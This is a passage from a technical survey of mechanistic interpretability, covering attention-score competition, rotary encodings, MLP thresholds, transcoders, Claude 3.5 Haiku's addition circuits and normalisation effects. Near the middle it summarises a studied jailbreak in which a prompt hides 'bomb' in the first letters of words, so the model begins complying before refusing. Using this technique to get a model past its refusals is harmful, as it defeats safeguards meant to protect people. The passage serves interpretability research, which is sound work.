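QK attributions explain the score at one position, but the attention weight depends on the scores at all positions. If the word "If" has a score of 4 and the only other position has a score of 0, "If" gets a weight of 0.98. Adding a third position with a score of 5 cuts this weight to 0.27, but the attributions for "If" stay the same. Kamath and colleagues can list attributions for every position, but they have no automatic way to find which competing positions matter. Luger and colleagues add that a head could implement "attend to A if present, otherwise B" by scoring A higher, and that studying one pair of tokens at a time would never reveal this.

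Such competition occurs in GPT-2 small. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, trained an SAE on the output of every head and tried to describe each output feature with rules about pairs of input features. One feature in the first layer is active when "then" follows an earlier "If". Another seems to respond to the end of a web address, where "com" follows "://". But if "twitter" appears in the text, it draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature. Someone who looked only at texts where the feature is active would probably miss this exception.

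Friedman and colleagues call these rival inputs distractors. To find distractors, they took the strongest pair for each output feature and looked for another key-side feature with a higher score and a negative effect on the output. Their figures for how common distractors are range from over a fourth of features to a majority. Between 5% and 25% of texts that contained a feature's usual pattern also contained its distractor, and activations were lower in those texts. For first-layer features, they also added one to four copies of the distracting word to the start of texts that normally activate the feature. Activation fell as they added more copies.

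Competition between tokens for attention also lets a head track how many times a word occurs. If a word and the first token of the text have equal scores, one occurrence of the word gets half of the attention, two get two thirds between them, and three get three quarters. A feature that depends on what the head copies from that word will grow with the number of occurrences, though by less each time. Friedman and colleagues found a feature in GPT-2 small's first layer that tends to be more active when "games" appears several times. In such a case, the effect of one "games" token depends on how many others there are.

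### Position and the number of pairs

Many current models use rotary position encodings, which rotate the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on their positions in the text. The score becomes

$$e_{ts} = \frac{x_t^{\top} W_Q^{\top} R_{s-t} W_K\, x_s}{\sqrt{d_h}},$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the query and key matrices and $R_{s-t}$ is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens. It is still bilinear, so it still splits into pairs of features, but a pair no longer has one fixed weight. Suppose a pair adds 2 to the score at a distance of zero and lies in a plane that turns by 0.1 radians per token. At a distance of 10 tokens it adds 1.08, at 16 it adds almost nothing, and at 31 it subtracts 2. Real heads combine many planes that turn at different speeds, so the change is rarely this neat.

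Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that rotary encodings add positional information that is not in the residual stream, though they expect the method to extend to all the common designs that they know of. Their account of "Aunt Sally" leaves out position. If a text mentioned several aunts, the model would presumably have to attend to the most recent one, and the feature pairs they found don't explain how it would do this.

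The number of pairs is a more practical difficulty. With 100 features active at each of two positions, a single score has 10,000 terms. In the weights, a dictionary of 16,384 features gives about 268 million pairs per head. Friedman and colleagues reduced the number by keeping only the 100 most promising key-side features for each output feature, and the 100 best query-side partners for each of those. Around 100 of the resulting rules described a majority of the output features well, but the rules did worse in later layers. The rules also use only one feature at each position, whereas a real score may depend on a balance between positive and negative pairs.

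Even a complete list of pairs for one text doesn't establish a general rule. Luger and colleagues computed attributions for individual years, which suggested that the head that joins the two tokens of a year would work for every year from 1000 to 1999. When they tried each year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

Another approach is to make the model's attention sparse before analyzing it. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) applies the same division into query-side and key-side features to such a model. In one example, a small set of heads links two tokens, and key-side features related to "large" and "opposite" help explain the link. Fewer heads are easier to study, but the sparse model may not do the task the same way as the original.

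### Pair weights without any text

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, computed pair weights for whole dictionaries in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For every head in the layer after an SAE, they scored each feature as a query against each feature as a key. They then applied a softmax over all the keys, as if the head could attend to every feature in the dictionary at once.

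A query specialist is a feature that, in at least one head, gives more than 95% of its attention to ten keys. In Gemma-2-2B, 40% of features are query specialists, compared with 54% in Gemma-2-9B and 10% in Llama-3.1-8B. A key hub is a feature that gets more than 25% of the attention, on average, from the ten queries that attend to it most. Key hubs are rarer, making up only 3% of features in Gemma-2-2B, 6% in Gemma-2-9B and 1% in Llama-3.1-8B. These percentages depend heavily on the thresholds and on the size of the dictionary. Llama's dictionary has twice as many features as Gemma-2-9B's, so each query's attention is divided among twice as many keys.

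Liu and Deng then ablated these features on real text and measured the change in the head identified from the weights. For comparison, they ablated features that were neither specialists nor hubs but had write vectors of similar length and were active on the same token. In at least 93% of pairs, removing the query specialist changed the attention pattern more than removing the comparison feature did, typically by a factor of about 100. The median change, measured as KL divergence, ranged from 0.01 to 0.25 across layers. If a head attended equally to two positions, a change of this size would raise the weight on one of them from 0.50 to between 0.57 and 0.81.

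The absolute effects of key hubs were much smaller. Removing one changed the average attention from later tokens by about 0.001, which was still 9 to 37 times the effect of removing its counterpart. This small average means that attention from most of the 50 to 80 later tokens barely changed, though it may have changed more for a few. The weights are therefore good for identifying which features can affect a head, but much less useful for predicting how strongly they will do so in a given text.

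The method also simplifies by covering only the next layer's attention and normalising each write direction separately, though the normalisation hardly changed the ranking of features. The derivation has no rotary term, so the scores correspond to a distance of zero between tokens. Competition against the whole dictionary is far harsher than in real text, where only a small fraction of features are active.

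In most layers of the Gemma models, features that promote a clear group of tokens scored lower in attention than other features. Features that seem meaningless when judged by the tokens they promote may therefore be important for directing attention. This pattern is not general, since Llama's early layers showed the opposite for features that recognise particular input tokens.

### Looking for fewer directions

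The singular value decomposition that Merullo and colleagues used also works on $W$. In a head with $d_h = 64$, it splits the score into at most 64 terms, however many features the dictionary has. Each term multiplies a reading along one singular direction at the query position by a reading along another at the key position. If these directions matched real features, a researcher could explain a score without training an SAE or sorting through thousands of feature pairs.

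Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, investigated when this should happen. They proved that if a head has to give a high score exactly when feature $x$ is in the query and feature $y$ is in the key, training leads to a matrix $W$ with a single singular direction on each side. These directions are $x$ and $y$ if the model's features spread evenly in all directions; otherwise, correlations between features tilt them away from $x$ and $y$. In a toy model with 100 features in 50 dimensions, a head that had to recognise 20 pairs learned singular vectors aligned with all of them.

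Franco and colleagues also report evidence from GPT-2 and Pythia that is consistent with a prediction of their account. But alignment is most plausible when a head responds to a few distinct pairs. In the answer-selection head that Luger and colleagues studied, many different features map to similar key directions, so one singular direction could represent the whole group.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a property that the researcher chooses. They collect keys that match the query in that property and keys that don't, average the products of query and key vectors in each group, and subtract:

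$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k^{\top} \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[q k^{\top} \mid \text{no match}].$$

Anything that affects both groups equally cancels out in $\Delta C$, and the main singular directions of $\Delta C$ show where the head represents the property. One test of this method used heads in Llama 3.1-8B that attend to items of a requested category in a list. One direction was enough for each of five categories, such as fruits and animals. Swapping the keys' components in the five-dimensional space spanned by these directions moved much of the attention from an item in the requested category to one outside it, far more than swapping random components did.

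They also studied prompts that describe objects in labelled boxes, followed by a question about which box holds one of them, such as the jam. The heads used both the order in which the objects appeared, which occupied two or three dimensions, and the object's identity, which occupied nine or ten. Swapping either component moved some of the attention to another box, and swapping both moved most of it.

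The method finds only properties that someone looks for. In toy heads where Lee and colleagues knew every relevant property, swapping the components moved all of the attention. In Llama, swapping the category components left some of the attention in place, and part of the scores in the box task remained unexplained. These heads must therefore also depend on features that nobody has identified.

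## Influence through the MLP's nonlinearity

Suppose a model has to name the capital of Texas, and the features "Texas" and "capital city" are both active at the final token. The "Austin" feature should become active only when both of them are. MLP neurons can detect this combination because each one applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs. Adding vectors in the residual stream isn't enough, because each feature contributes the same amount whether or not the other is active.

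### A neuron as a threshold

Let $s$ be the activation of "Texas" and $c$ that of "capital city", each either 0 or 1. A neuron with a ReLU could compute

$$n = \mathrm{ReLU}(s + c - 1.5).$$

If only one of the features is active, the sum is −0.5 and the output is zero. If both are active, the output is 0.5, so the neuron adds 0.5 times its output vector to the residual stream. That vector can point in any direction, so a later feature can depend on "Texas" and "capital city" even if its read direction is orthogonal to both of their directions.

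Attribution and ablation give different results for this neuron. When both features are active, the gradient with respect to $s$ is 1, so the attribution to "Texas" is 1. But removing "Texas" lowers the output by only 0.5, because the output reaches its minimum of zero once half of that feature's contribution is gone. The same is true of "capital city", so the attributions add up to 2 and the ablation effects to 1, for an output of 0.5. When "capital city" is off, the gradient is 0 and removing "Texas" changes nothing, so both measures give "Texas" zero influence, although it supplies two thirds of the neuron's threshold of 1.5.

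Other weights and offsets give other gates. $\mathrm{ReLU}(s + c - 0.5)$ is active if either feature is, so it works roughly like OR. $\mathrm{ReLU}(s - c)$ is active only when $s$ is present without $c$, so $c$ can block the effect of $s$.

A real MLP has thousands of neurons. Let neuron $n$ have read direction $r_n$, offset $b_n$ and output vector $o_n$, and leave normalisation aside. The MLP then contributes

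$$\sum_n (v \cdot o_n)\, \sigma(z_n), \qquad z_n = r_n \cdot x' + b_n$$

to a target with read direction $v$, where $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. A small rise in the activation of a source with write direction $u$ changes this at the rate

$$\sum_n (v \cdot o_n)\, \sigma'(z_n)\, (r_n \cdot u).$$

Training fixes the two dot products, but the slope $\sigma'(z_n)$ depends on which other features are active. For a ReLU, the slope is either 0 or 1, so context changes a feature's influence by switching neurons on and off. The MLP is exactly linear as long as the same neurons stay on.

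This route should fail the linearity test. With "capital city" at 1, raising "Texas" from 1 to 2 triples the neuron's output from 0.5 to 1.5. The effects of separate sources also don't add, since each source has no effect alone but the two together activate the neuron. For the same reason, the influence depends heavily on context. The influence stays at one token position and should also be selective, because a source affects only neurons that read its direction and are close enough to their thresholds, and through them only the targets that read those neurons' output vectors.

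### Smooth and gated neurons

GPT-2 and the Pythia models use GELU, a smooth function that multiplies its input $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. In the example, the neuron's output becomes 0.35 with both features active, −0.15 with one and −0.10 with neither. Removing "Texas" when both are active still lowers the output by 0.5, but the gradient there is 0.87 instead of 1. With "capital city" off, the gradient is 0.13 instead of 0. Because this gradient isn't zero, attribution no longer misses the source completely, although it can still be far too low.

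Many current models, including the Llama family, use gated neurons. In the SwiGLU design, each neuron takes two readings of the stream and multiplies them after passing one through a smooth function:

$$n = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(w \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The output is 0.73 when the first reading, $s$, and the second, $c$, are both 1, and zero when either is 0, so the neuron works like AND without needing an offset. Doubling $c$ doubles the output. If other features push $c$ to −1 while $s$ stays at 1, the output is −0.73, so the source's effect has changed sign. With a single ReLU neuron, context can remove a source's effect but can't reverse it.

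Leaving out the SiLU gives a bilinear layer, which *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) writes as $(Wx) \odot (Vx)$, where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) reports that models with such layers still perform competitively. These layers are easier to interpret because a fixed table of weights, with one entry for each combination of two input directions and an output direction, describes the whole layer. Two features' joint contribution to an output direction is the product of their activations and a fixed number, as with the pair weights in attention scores. Pearce and colleagues analysed these tables with eigendecomposition and found interpretable structure in toy tasks, image classifiers and language models. These results are evidence that multiplication alone can do much of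 what MLPs need nonlinearity for, but the method doesn't directly apply to models trained with SwiGLU or GELU.

### Moving the threshold into the feature

The derivative from an SAE feature before a real MLP to one after it passes through every neuron and changes with the text. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the problem using a feature for Polish surnames. A researcher may find, in an experiment on one text, that this feature helps activate another feature after the MLP. But the researcher can't tell from that experiment whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether the Polish feature is sometimes active without having it.

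Transcoders, which approximate MLPs with sparse features, let us separate the part of a feature's influence that depends on the text from the part that is fixed. Leaving attention aside, the edge from a source to a target is the source's activation on the text times the fixed virtual weight between them. We can therefore use the weights alone to guess what activates a feature. For one transcoder feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues took the dot product of the feature's read direction with every token's embedding. The highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature probably responds to Eastern European surnames, mainly Polish ones.

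The nonlinearity has moved to each feature's own threshold, so influence that passes through a feature is nonlinear even though the edges into it are linear. Suppose a transcoder feature for "Austin" has a weight of 1 from "Texas", a weight of 1 from "capital city" and an offset of −1.5. The edge from "Texas" is 1 whether or not "capital city" is active, but the pre-activation is 0.5 with "capital city" and −0.5 without it. The "Austin" feature is active and able to influence anything else only in the first case.

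A fixed weight therefore shows only a source's potential influence. WeightLens, a method by Golimblevskaia and colleagues, treats a weight as meaningful only if it is much larger than the feature's other weights. It then runs each candidate token through the model and keeps the token only if it activates the feature. Some connections that look strong in the weights do not hold in every context.

Transcoders seem to provide these simpler edges with little loss of interpretability. In a blind comparison of 50 transcoder features and 50 SAE features from one layer of Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable. For cross-layer transcoders, Ameisen and colleagues tested whether one feature's influence on another in the graph predicts the effect on the second of ablating the first. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is high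 enough to help choose what to test, but many individual predictions could still be wrong.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition provides a clear example of features combining to make new ones. Ameisen and colleagues found two main groups of features on the final token when Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". One group handles the last digits. Features for adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "_6 + _9" feature, which promotes sums ending in 5. The other group estimates the size of the sum and activates a "sum near 92" feature, and together the two groups give 95.

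The "_6 + _9" feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table, so Ameisen and colleagues call it a lookup table feature. They also show why the model can't go straight from the two numbers to their sum. Suppose a feature adds up a contribution $p_i$ from the first number and $q_j$ from the second, plus an offset $b$, so that its pre-activation is $h(i,j) = p_i + q_j + b$. Then

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4).$$

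If a feature meant to detect a sum of 5 is active for both 1+4 and 2+3, at least one of 1+3 and 2+4 must also exceed the threshold, so the feature will respond to a wrong sum too. Lookup features avoid this by first detecting particular combinations, much like an AND. A later feature can then respond to any of several combinations, much like an OR. In the weights of the 18-layer research model, for example, a feature for "say a number ending in 5" gets input from both the "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" features.

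This constraint applies to transcoder features and to neurons that apply a threshold to one weighted sum, but gated neurons can avoid it. For example, a SwiGLU neuron that receives $s - c$ in both its gate and its linear branch has a positive output when exactly one of the two features is active, and zero when both or neither are. In a model with gated MLPs, some of the lookup features may be steps that only the dictionary needs.

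Ameisen and colleagues tested the circuit by setting groups of features to the negative of their original activations. Reversing the "_6" features suppressed the "_6 + _9" feature and the features for sums ending in 5, but left the size estimate mostly unchanged. The model then answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. Reversing "_9" gave 91 rather than the 92 one might expect from 6 + 6, so they warn against over-interpreting the exact numbers. Reversing the lookup feature spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers, which is consistent with the model having kept its estimate of the sum's size but lost the last digit.

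Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that the same lookup feature is active in texts that don't look like arithmetic, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, so adding 36 gives the year of publication, 1995. When they replaced this "_6 + _9" feature with a "_9 + _9" feature, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is strong evidence that the feature represents the combination of digits rather than a habit of completing sums in one format. Suppressing the feature affected the output mainly through the later features it activates and had little direct effect.

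The later effects of such a feature can also depend on context. The model correctly completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with "27". The "4 + 5" features make the answer "9" more likely, but they also combine with features for the type of expression to activate the steps that lead to 27. Lindsey and colleagues describe these two effects on the final answer as having opposite signs. Averaging over many texts could therefore make the "4 + 5" features look much less important than they are.

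### Pairs that look like logic gates

Finding many such combinations at once is harder. As described in the section on influence, Balcells and colleagues found two features in GPT-2 small that were active nearly every time a later "Estonia" feature was. They looked for later features with exactly two such partners, using a cut-off of 0.999. In one AND-like group, a feature for sheep and one for the word "Lamb" precede a feature for mentions of lamb. In the OR-like groups, either of two earlier features is almost always enough for the later feature to be active. In one of these groups, one earlier feature covers organisations with "Life" in their names, the other covers terms such as "MetLife Stadium" and "Half-Life", and the later feature covers the word "Life".

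These statistics check only half of what each gate should do. The AND-like test shows that both earlier features are active whenever the later one is, but not that the later one is active whenever both earlier ones are. For example, the features for Baltic countries and Estonian place names might both be active on "Latvia" while the "Estonia" feature stays off. Similarly, the OR-like test doesn't rule out that the later feature also responds to many other inputs.

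Even a perfect match wouldn't show that an MLP neuron combined the features. The dictionaries describe the residual stream before and after a whole layer, so attention could have contributed. Ablating one feature at a time would miss an OR gate, so the experiment must remove each feature separately and then both together, or add each one to texts where it is missing.

### How known names suppress "can't answer" features

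Features can also suppress each other. Lindsey and colleagues studied why Claude 3.5 Haiku answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays but declines when asked the same about the invented "Michael Batkin". Features that respond to the general chat format activate a group of "can't answer" features, so declining seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this activation. When a name is familiar, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress both the "can't answer" features and the features for unfamiliar names.

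Lindsey and colleagues tested this by activating and suppressing the features. When they activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, the model named apparently random sports, including chess. When they suppressed those features on the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the "unknown names" features on the Jordan prompt didn't make it decline to answer. The experiments also needed activations far above those on the original prompts. The suppression appears to be real, but Lindsey and colleagues think they have found only part of the mechanism.

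The same features help explain one kind of false answer. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he didn't write. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. Suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. The familiar name had apparently activated these features, which led the model to answer instead of declining.

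Because of the threshold, even weak recognition of a name can turn off a model's "can't answer" feature when the model doesn't know the answer. Suppose the default input adds 1 to the feature's pre-activation, its threshold is zero, and a "known entity" feature at full strength subtracts 1.5. The pre-activation is then −0.5, so the "can't answer" feature is off. The known-entity feature needs only two thirds of its full strength to turn it off. Removing the known-entity feature raises the "can't answer" activation from 0 to 1, but the gradient is zero because the target starts below its threshold. Attribution patching would therefore miss the suppression.

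### Features that are missing from the graph

Attribution graphs leave out suppressed features and therefore the edges that suppressed them. The dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku has more than 100,000 inactive features for each active one. Most are irrelevant to the prompt, but a few might have changed the answer if they had not been suppressed.

A researcher who suspects a particular inactive feature can add it to the graph. Otherwise, they can look for candidates by comparing two similar prompts, as with Jordan and Batkin. Ameisen and colleagues also suggest looking for features that are "one ablation away" from being active. This search would find the "can't answer" feature, because removing the known-entity feature's −1.5 raises the pre-activation from −0.5 to 1. If two features each subtracted 1.5, the pre-activation would be −2, and removing either one would raise it only to −0.5, so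 the search would miss the "can't answer" feature.

A feature may also be inactive because one of its positive inputs is missing. Lindsey and colleagues studied a prompt that hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of other words and asked how to make one. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the word and began to comply before refusing. The graphs for the first words after "BOMB" contained no strong path to a refusal, but they didn't show why the path was missing. The researchers compared this prompt with a direct request, which the model refuses, and found two features related to harmful requests or refusals that differed. On the hidden-word prompt, these features were only weakly active, at about 30% and 10% of their maximum on the direct request.

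The researchers suspected that the model had features for "bomb" and for a request for instructions but hadn't combined them into "make a bomb". When they activated a "make a bomb" feature on the word "bomb", at ten times the value it reached later in the response, "harmful request" features became active and the model could refuse at once. Steering with more general "bomb" features raised the probability of refusal to at most 6%. This looks much like a missing input to an AND gate. But the intervention led to a refusal only when the attention patterns could also change, so thresholds weren't the whole explanation.

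### How nonlinear MLPs are in practice

The cases so far show that MLPs can combine features nonlinearly, but not how often they do. One way to find out is to describe the input and output of an MLP with features and examine the map between them. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. They trained one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output at the same time. Apart from the usual reconstruction errors, the training penalised the sum

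$$\sum_{i,j} \left| \frac{\partial a^{\text{out}}_i}{\partial a^{\text{in}}_j} \right|,$$

which pushes each output feature to depend on only a few input features. The matrix of these derivatives, called the Jacobian, would have about 4 billion entries per token for Pythia-410M. But each SAE allows only 32 active features, so at most 32 × 32, or 1,024, of the derivatives can be non-zero. This reduced the computing cost enough that training a pair took only about twice as long as training one ordinary SAE.

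The resulting features had far fewer large derivatives between them than ordinary SAE features, with only slightly worse reconstruction. The derivatives could also be made much sparser in trained models than in models with random weights, so the sparsity probably reflects something the models learned. Farnik and colleagues report that the map between these features is mostly linear, so the derivatives are a good guide to how the features depend on each other.

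This result applies to features trained to have simple connections, and other features of the same MLP could interact more. A derivative also describes only features already active. In the "Texas" example, the derivative is zero until "capital city" appears, so a Jacobian that is sparse on each text can omit connections that matter on other texts.

A more direct test is to replace an MLP with a linear map and measure how much worse the model gets. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) fitted the best linear map from each MLP's input to its output on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, then used it in place of the MLP. The table shows how much replacing a single layer's MLP raised perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step.

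| Model | Cheapest layer | Costliest layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 1.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.38% | 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 8.6% | 118% |
| Pythia-410M | 3.1% | 29% |
| Pythia-1B | 7.4% | 32% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1.9% | 513% |

The effect of replacing an MLP varies widely even within one model. In Pythia-2.8B, replacing any one of the MLPs in layers 7 to 15 worsened performance by less than 4%, while replacing the one in layer 0 ruined the model. The figures for GPT-2 Medium leave out its first layer, which Balogh calls catastrophic to replace, and those for the three smaller Pythia models cover only five or six layers each. GPT-2 and Pythia differ in how they arrange attention and MLPs and in how they encode position, and either difference may explain why GPT-2's MLPs are easier to replace.

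An average over tokens doesn't show where the nonlinearity matters. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the linear map raised the median token's loss by 0.003, but at the 95th percentile the increase was 0.45, which means the model gave the correct token about 36% less probability. So an MLP can be close to linear on most text and still do something like a table lookup on a small share of tokens. If arithmetic makes up little of the test text, losing the "_6 + _9" feature would barely change the perplexity.

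If thresholds matter, the same token should need the nonlinearity in some contexts but not in others. To test this, Balogh listed 221 tokens on which the linear map did badly in one set of Wikipedia articles. Of these, 149 also appeared often enough in other articles. The linear map still did badly on only 47 of them, and it did better than the MLP on 40. The correlation between the two sets was 0.04. Some of this instability may be noise, because a token needed only ten occurrences to get on the list, and a few extreme cases can dominate an average over so few. Classifiers that used the surrounding context scored at most 0.61, where guessing gives 0.5. These results are stronger evidence against a fixed list of "nonlinear tokens" than for any particular account of what the context does.

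Balogh also claims that the nonlinearity in some middle layers of GPT-2 Medium was harmful. Replacing four of its MLPs with linear maps and further training the rest of the model lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text by 13.5%. But further training with all the MLPs intact lowered it by 14.8%, so making the layers fully linear gave a slightly worse model. Using small learned gates to mix the linear map with the original MLP, which kept some of the nonlinearity, lowered perplexity the most, by 17.3%. All six models use GELU and have at most 2.8 billion parameters, so the percentages may be quite different for larger models with gated MLPs.

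## Influence through normalisation

The formulas for the other routes mostly omit normalisation. With normalisation, a source feature that lengthens the residual vector weakens every other feature a block reads, including those unrelated to the source.

### Two formulas and a derivative

Most language models use either LayerNorm or RMSNorm:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta, \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{r} \odot \gamma,$$

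$$\mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i - \mu)^2}, \qquad r = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}.$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors that rescale and shift each coordinate. (Implementations also add a tiny constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero.)

LayerNorm and RMSNorm are more alike than they look. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, notes that one can fold LayerNorm's mean subtraction, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ into the neighbouring matrices without changing the model's output. Only the division by the vector's size remains, and $\sigma$ and $r$ are equal when the vector's entries average zero.

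With $\gamma$ folded away, RMSNorm is $N(x) = x/r$. Since $r$ itself depends on $x$, the derivative has two parts:

$$\frac{\partial N}{\partial x} = \frac{1}{r}\left(I - \frac{x x^{\top}}{\lVert x \rVert^2}\right),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The factor $1/r$ rescales every change by the same amount. The bracket removes whatever part of a change points along $x$ itself, because $N(2x) = N(x)$ and a block can't detect a change in length alone.

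In the running example, $x = (2, 2, 1, 0)$, so $r$ is 1.5, and the source supplies the whole first coordinate. A small rise of $\varepsilon$ in the source's activation adds $(\varepsilon, 0, 0, 0)$ to the stream. Removing the part along $x$ leaves $(0.56, -0.44, -0.22, 0)\,\varepsilon$, and dividing by 1.5 gives $(0.37, -0.30, -0.15, 0)\,\varepsilon$. The rise therefore lowers the normalised values of the second and third coordinates, even though the source writes nothing to them.

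The table shows the effects of larger changes. The target's read direction is $(0.6, 0, 0, 0.8)$. The last column is the reading of a feature along the second coordinate, which is orthogonal to the source.

| Source's activation | $r$ | Target's reading | Target's reading with $r$ fixed at 1.5 | Orthogonal feature's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.12 | 0 | 0 | 1.79 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.33 |
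| 4 | 2.29 | 1.05 | 1.60 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 10.06 | 1.19 | 8.00 | 0.20 |

Doubling the source raises the target's reading by less than it would if the normalisation denominator were fixed, and the target's reading never exceeds 1.2, however strong the source becomes. Doubling the source also lowers the orthogonal feature's reading from 1.33 to 0.87, and removing the source raises it to 1.79.

### What the formula predicts

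The source in this example is unusually dominant, since it supplies four ninths of the vector's squared length. If a feature supplies 1% of the squared length and is orthogonal to the rest of the vector, doubling its activation raises $r$ by only about 1.5%, and removing it lowers $r$ by about 0.5%. This route should therefore be only mildly nonlinear for most features at their normal activations.

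In steering experiments, however, researchers often set features to many times their normal activation. Setting the same 1% feature to ten times its normal value raises $r$ by about 41% and lowers every other reading by about 29%, so some of the change in the model's behaviour could come from weakening everything else. A good control for this is to add a random vector of the same length, as in the selectivity test from the section on influence.

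Other features can change the source's contribution to the target by changing the total length of the vector. If they raise $r$ from 1.5 to 3, that contribution falls from 0.8 to 0.4. A source can also strengthen other features by partly cancelling what the stream already contains, which shortens the vector.

Each token position has its own $r$, so the effect stays at one position until an attention head carries it to another. It multiplies all the other readings at a position by the same factor, but it can still switch off some features and not others, because a feature's offset doesn't shrink along with its reading. If the orthogonal feature has an offset of −1, doubling the source lowers that feature's pre-activation from 0.33 to −0.13, which switches it off. With an offset of −0.5, its pre-activation would be 0.37 after the doubling, so it would stay on.

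The scale affects how sharply an attention head focuses. Lengthening the vector at the query position shrinks all of the head's scores there, which brings its attention weights closer together. In the earlier example, a lead of 4 in score gave a position a weight of 0.98. Raising $r$ at the query position from 1.5 to 2.29 cuts that lead to 2.6 and the weight to 0.93.

### The stream grows with depth

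In many models, the residual vector gets steadily longer from layer to layer. In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, its length grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, becoming nearly five times as great. The length also grows exponentially over long stretches of layers in several other open models and in Anthropic's 18-layer research model. However, it falls in some layers of some models, and the first token of a text follows a different curve.

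At 4.5% growth per layer, a vector written at layer 5 has about 73% of its original effect by layer 12 and about 20% by layer 41, even if no later block modifies it. The growth seems to come at least partly from the weights, because GPT-2 XL's OV matrices get larger with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs.

One conjecture is that the growth lets a model outweigh old information with larger new vectors instead of deleting it. To delete a vector, a block has to write its exact negative, but the block reads $x/r$ rather than $x$. Suppose a block multiplies the source's normalised reading by −1.5 and writes the result. When the source's activation is 2 and $r$ is 1.5, the block writes −2, which cancels the source exactly. If other features raise $r$ to 2, the block writes only −1.5, and a quarter of the source's vector remains. Writing new information at a larger size works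 whatever $r$ is.

The growth fits this conjecture but doesn't establish it. Heimersheim notes that the scale varies little between texts, apart from the first token and end-of-text markers, so a block with fixed weights could still approximately delete a vector. There is also evidence of deletion, such as the erasing heads that Janiak and colleagues found. *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream*, a forum post, reports that systematic ablations of SAE features show which layers write features into the stream and which remove them. The two mechanisms may well coexist.

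If old vectors do fade, a feature keeps its influence only if later layers write it again. That may be why ordinary transcoders found a long chain of Copenhagen features.

### Neurons that lower the model's confidence

A few neurons in the last MLP act mainly through normalisation. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues call them entropy neurons (*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, 2024), and others call them confidence neurons. These neurons have unusually large output weights but little direct effect on the logits (the scores a model gives to possible next tokens). Training penalises large weights, so the neurons probably do something useful.

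In GPT-2 small, the matrix that turns the final residual vector into logits maps about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions to almost zero. The confidence neurons write almost exclusively to those dimensions. Their output makes the vector longer, so the final normalisation shrinks its components in the other dimensions and the logits move closer together. The model becomes less confident, but the ranking of the tokens hardly changes.

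Suppose the output matrix ignores the fourth coordinate, the final vector is $(2, 2, 1, 0)$, and the top token's logit is 3 higher than that of the only other token. The top token then has a probability of 0.95. A neuron that writes 4 to the fourth coordinate raises $r$ from 1.5 to 2.5, which reduces the logit difference to 1.8 and the probability to 0.86. Direct logit attribution would assign this neuron an effect of zero.

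To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues set each neuron to its average activation and measured how much the model's loss changed. They then repeated this with the normalisation denominator frozen at its original value. Freezing the denominator made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 small, but it made a large difference for six confidence neurons, in some cases leaving only a small fraction of the change in loss.

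Normalisation accounted for about 80% of the effect of these neurons in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma. The reason is unclear, though the training method may matter. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia-160M, one trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and one trained without it. In the dropout version, the output matrix came closer to mapping some dimensions to zero. The mechanism doesn't depend on LayerNorm's mean subtraction, since it also occurs in LLaMA2, which uses RMSNorm and so doesn't subtract the mean.

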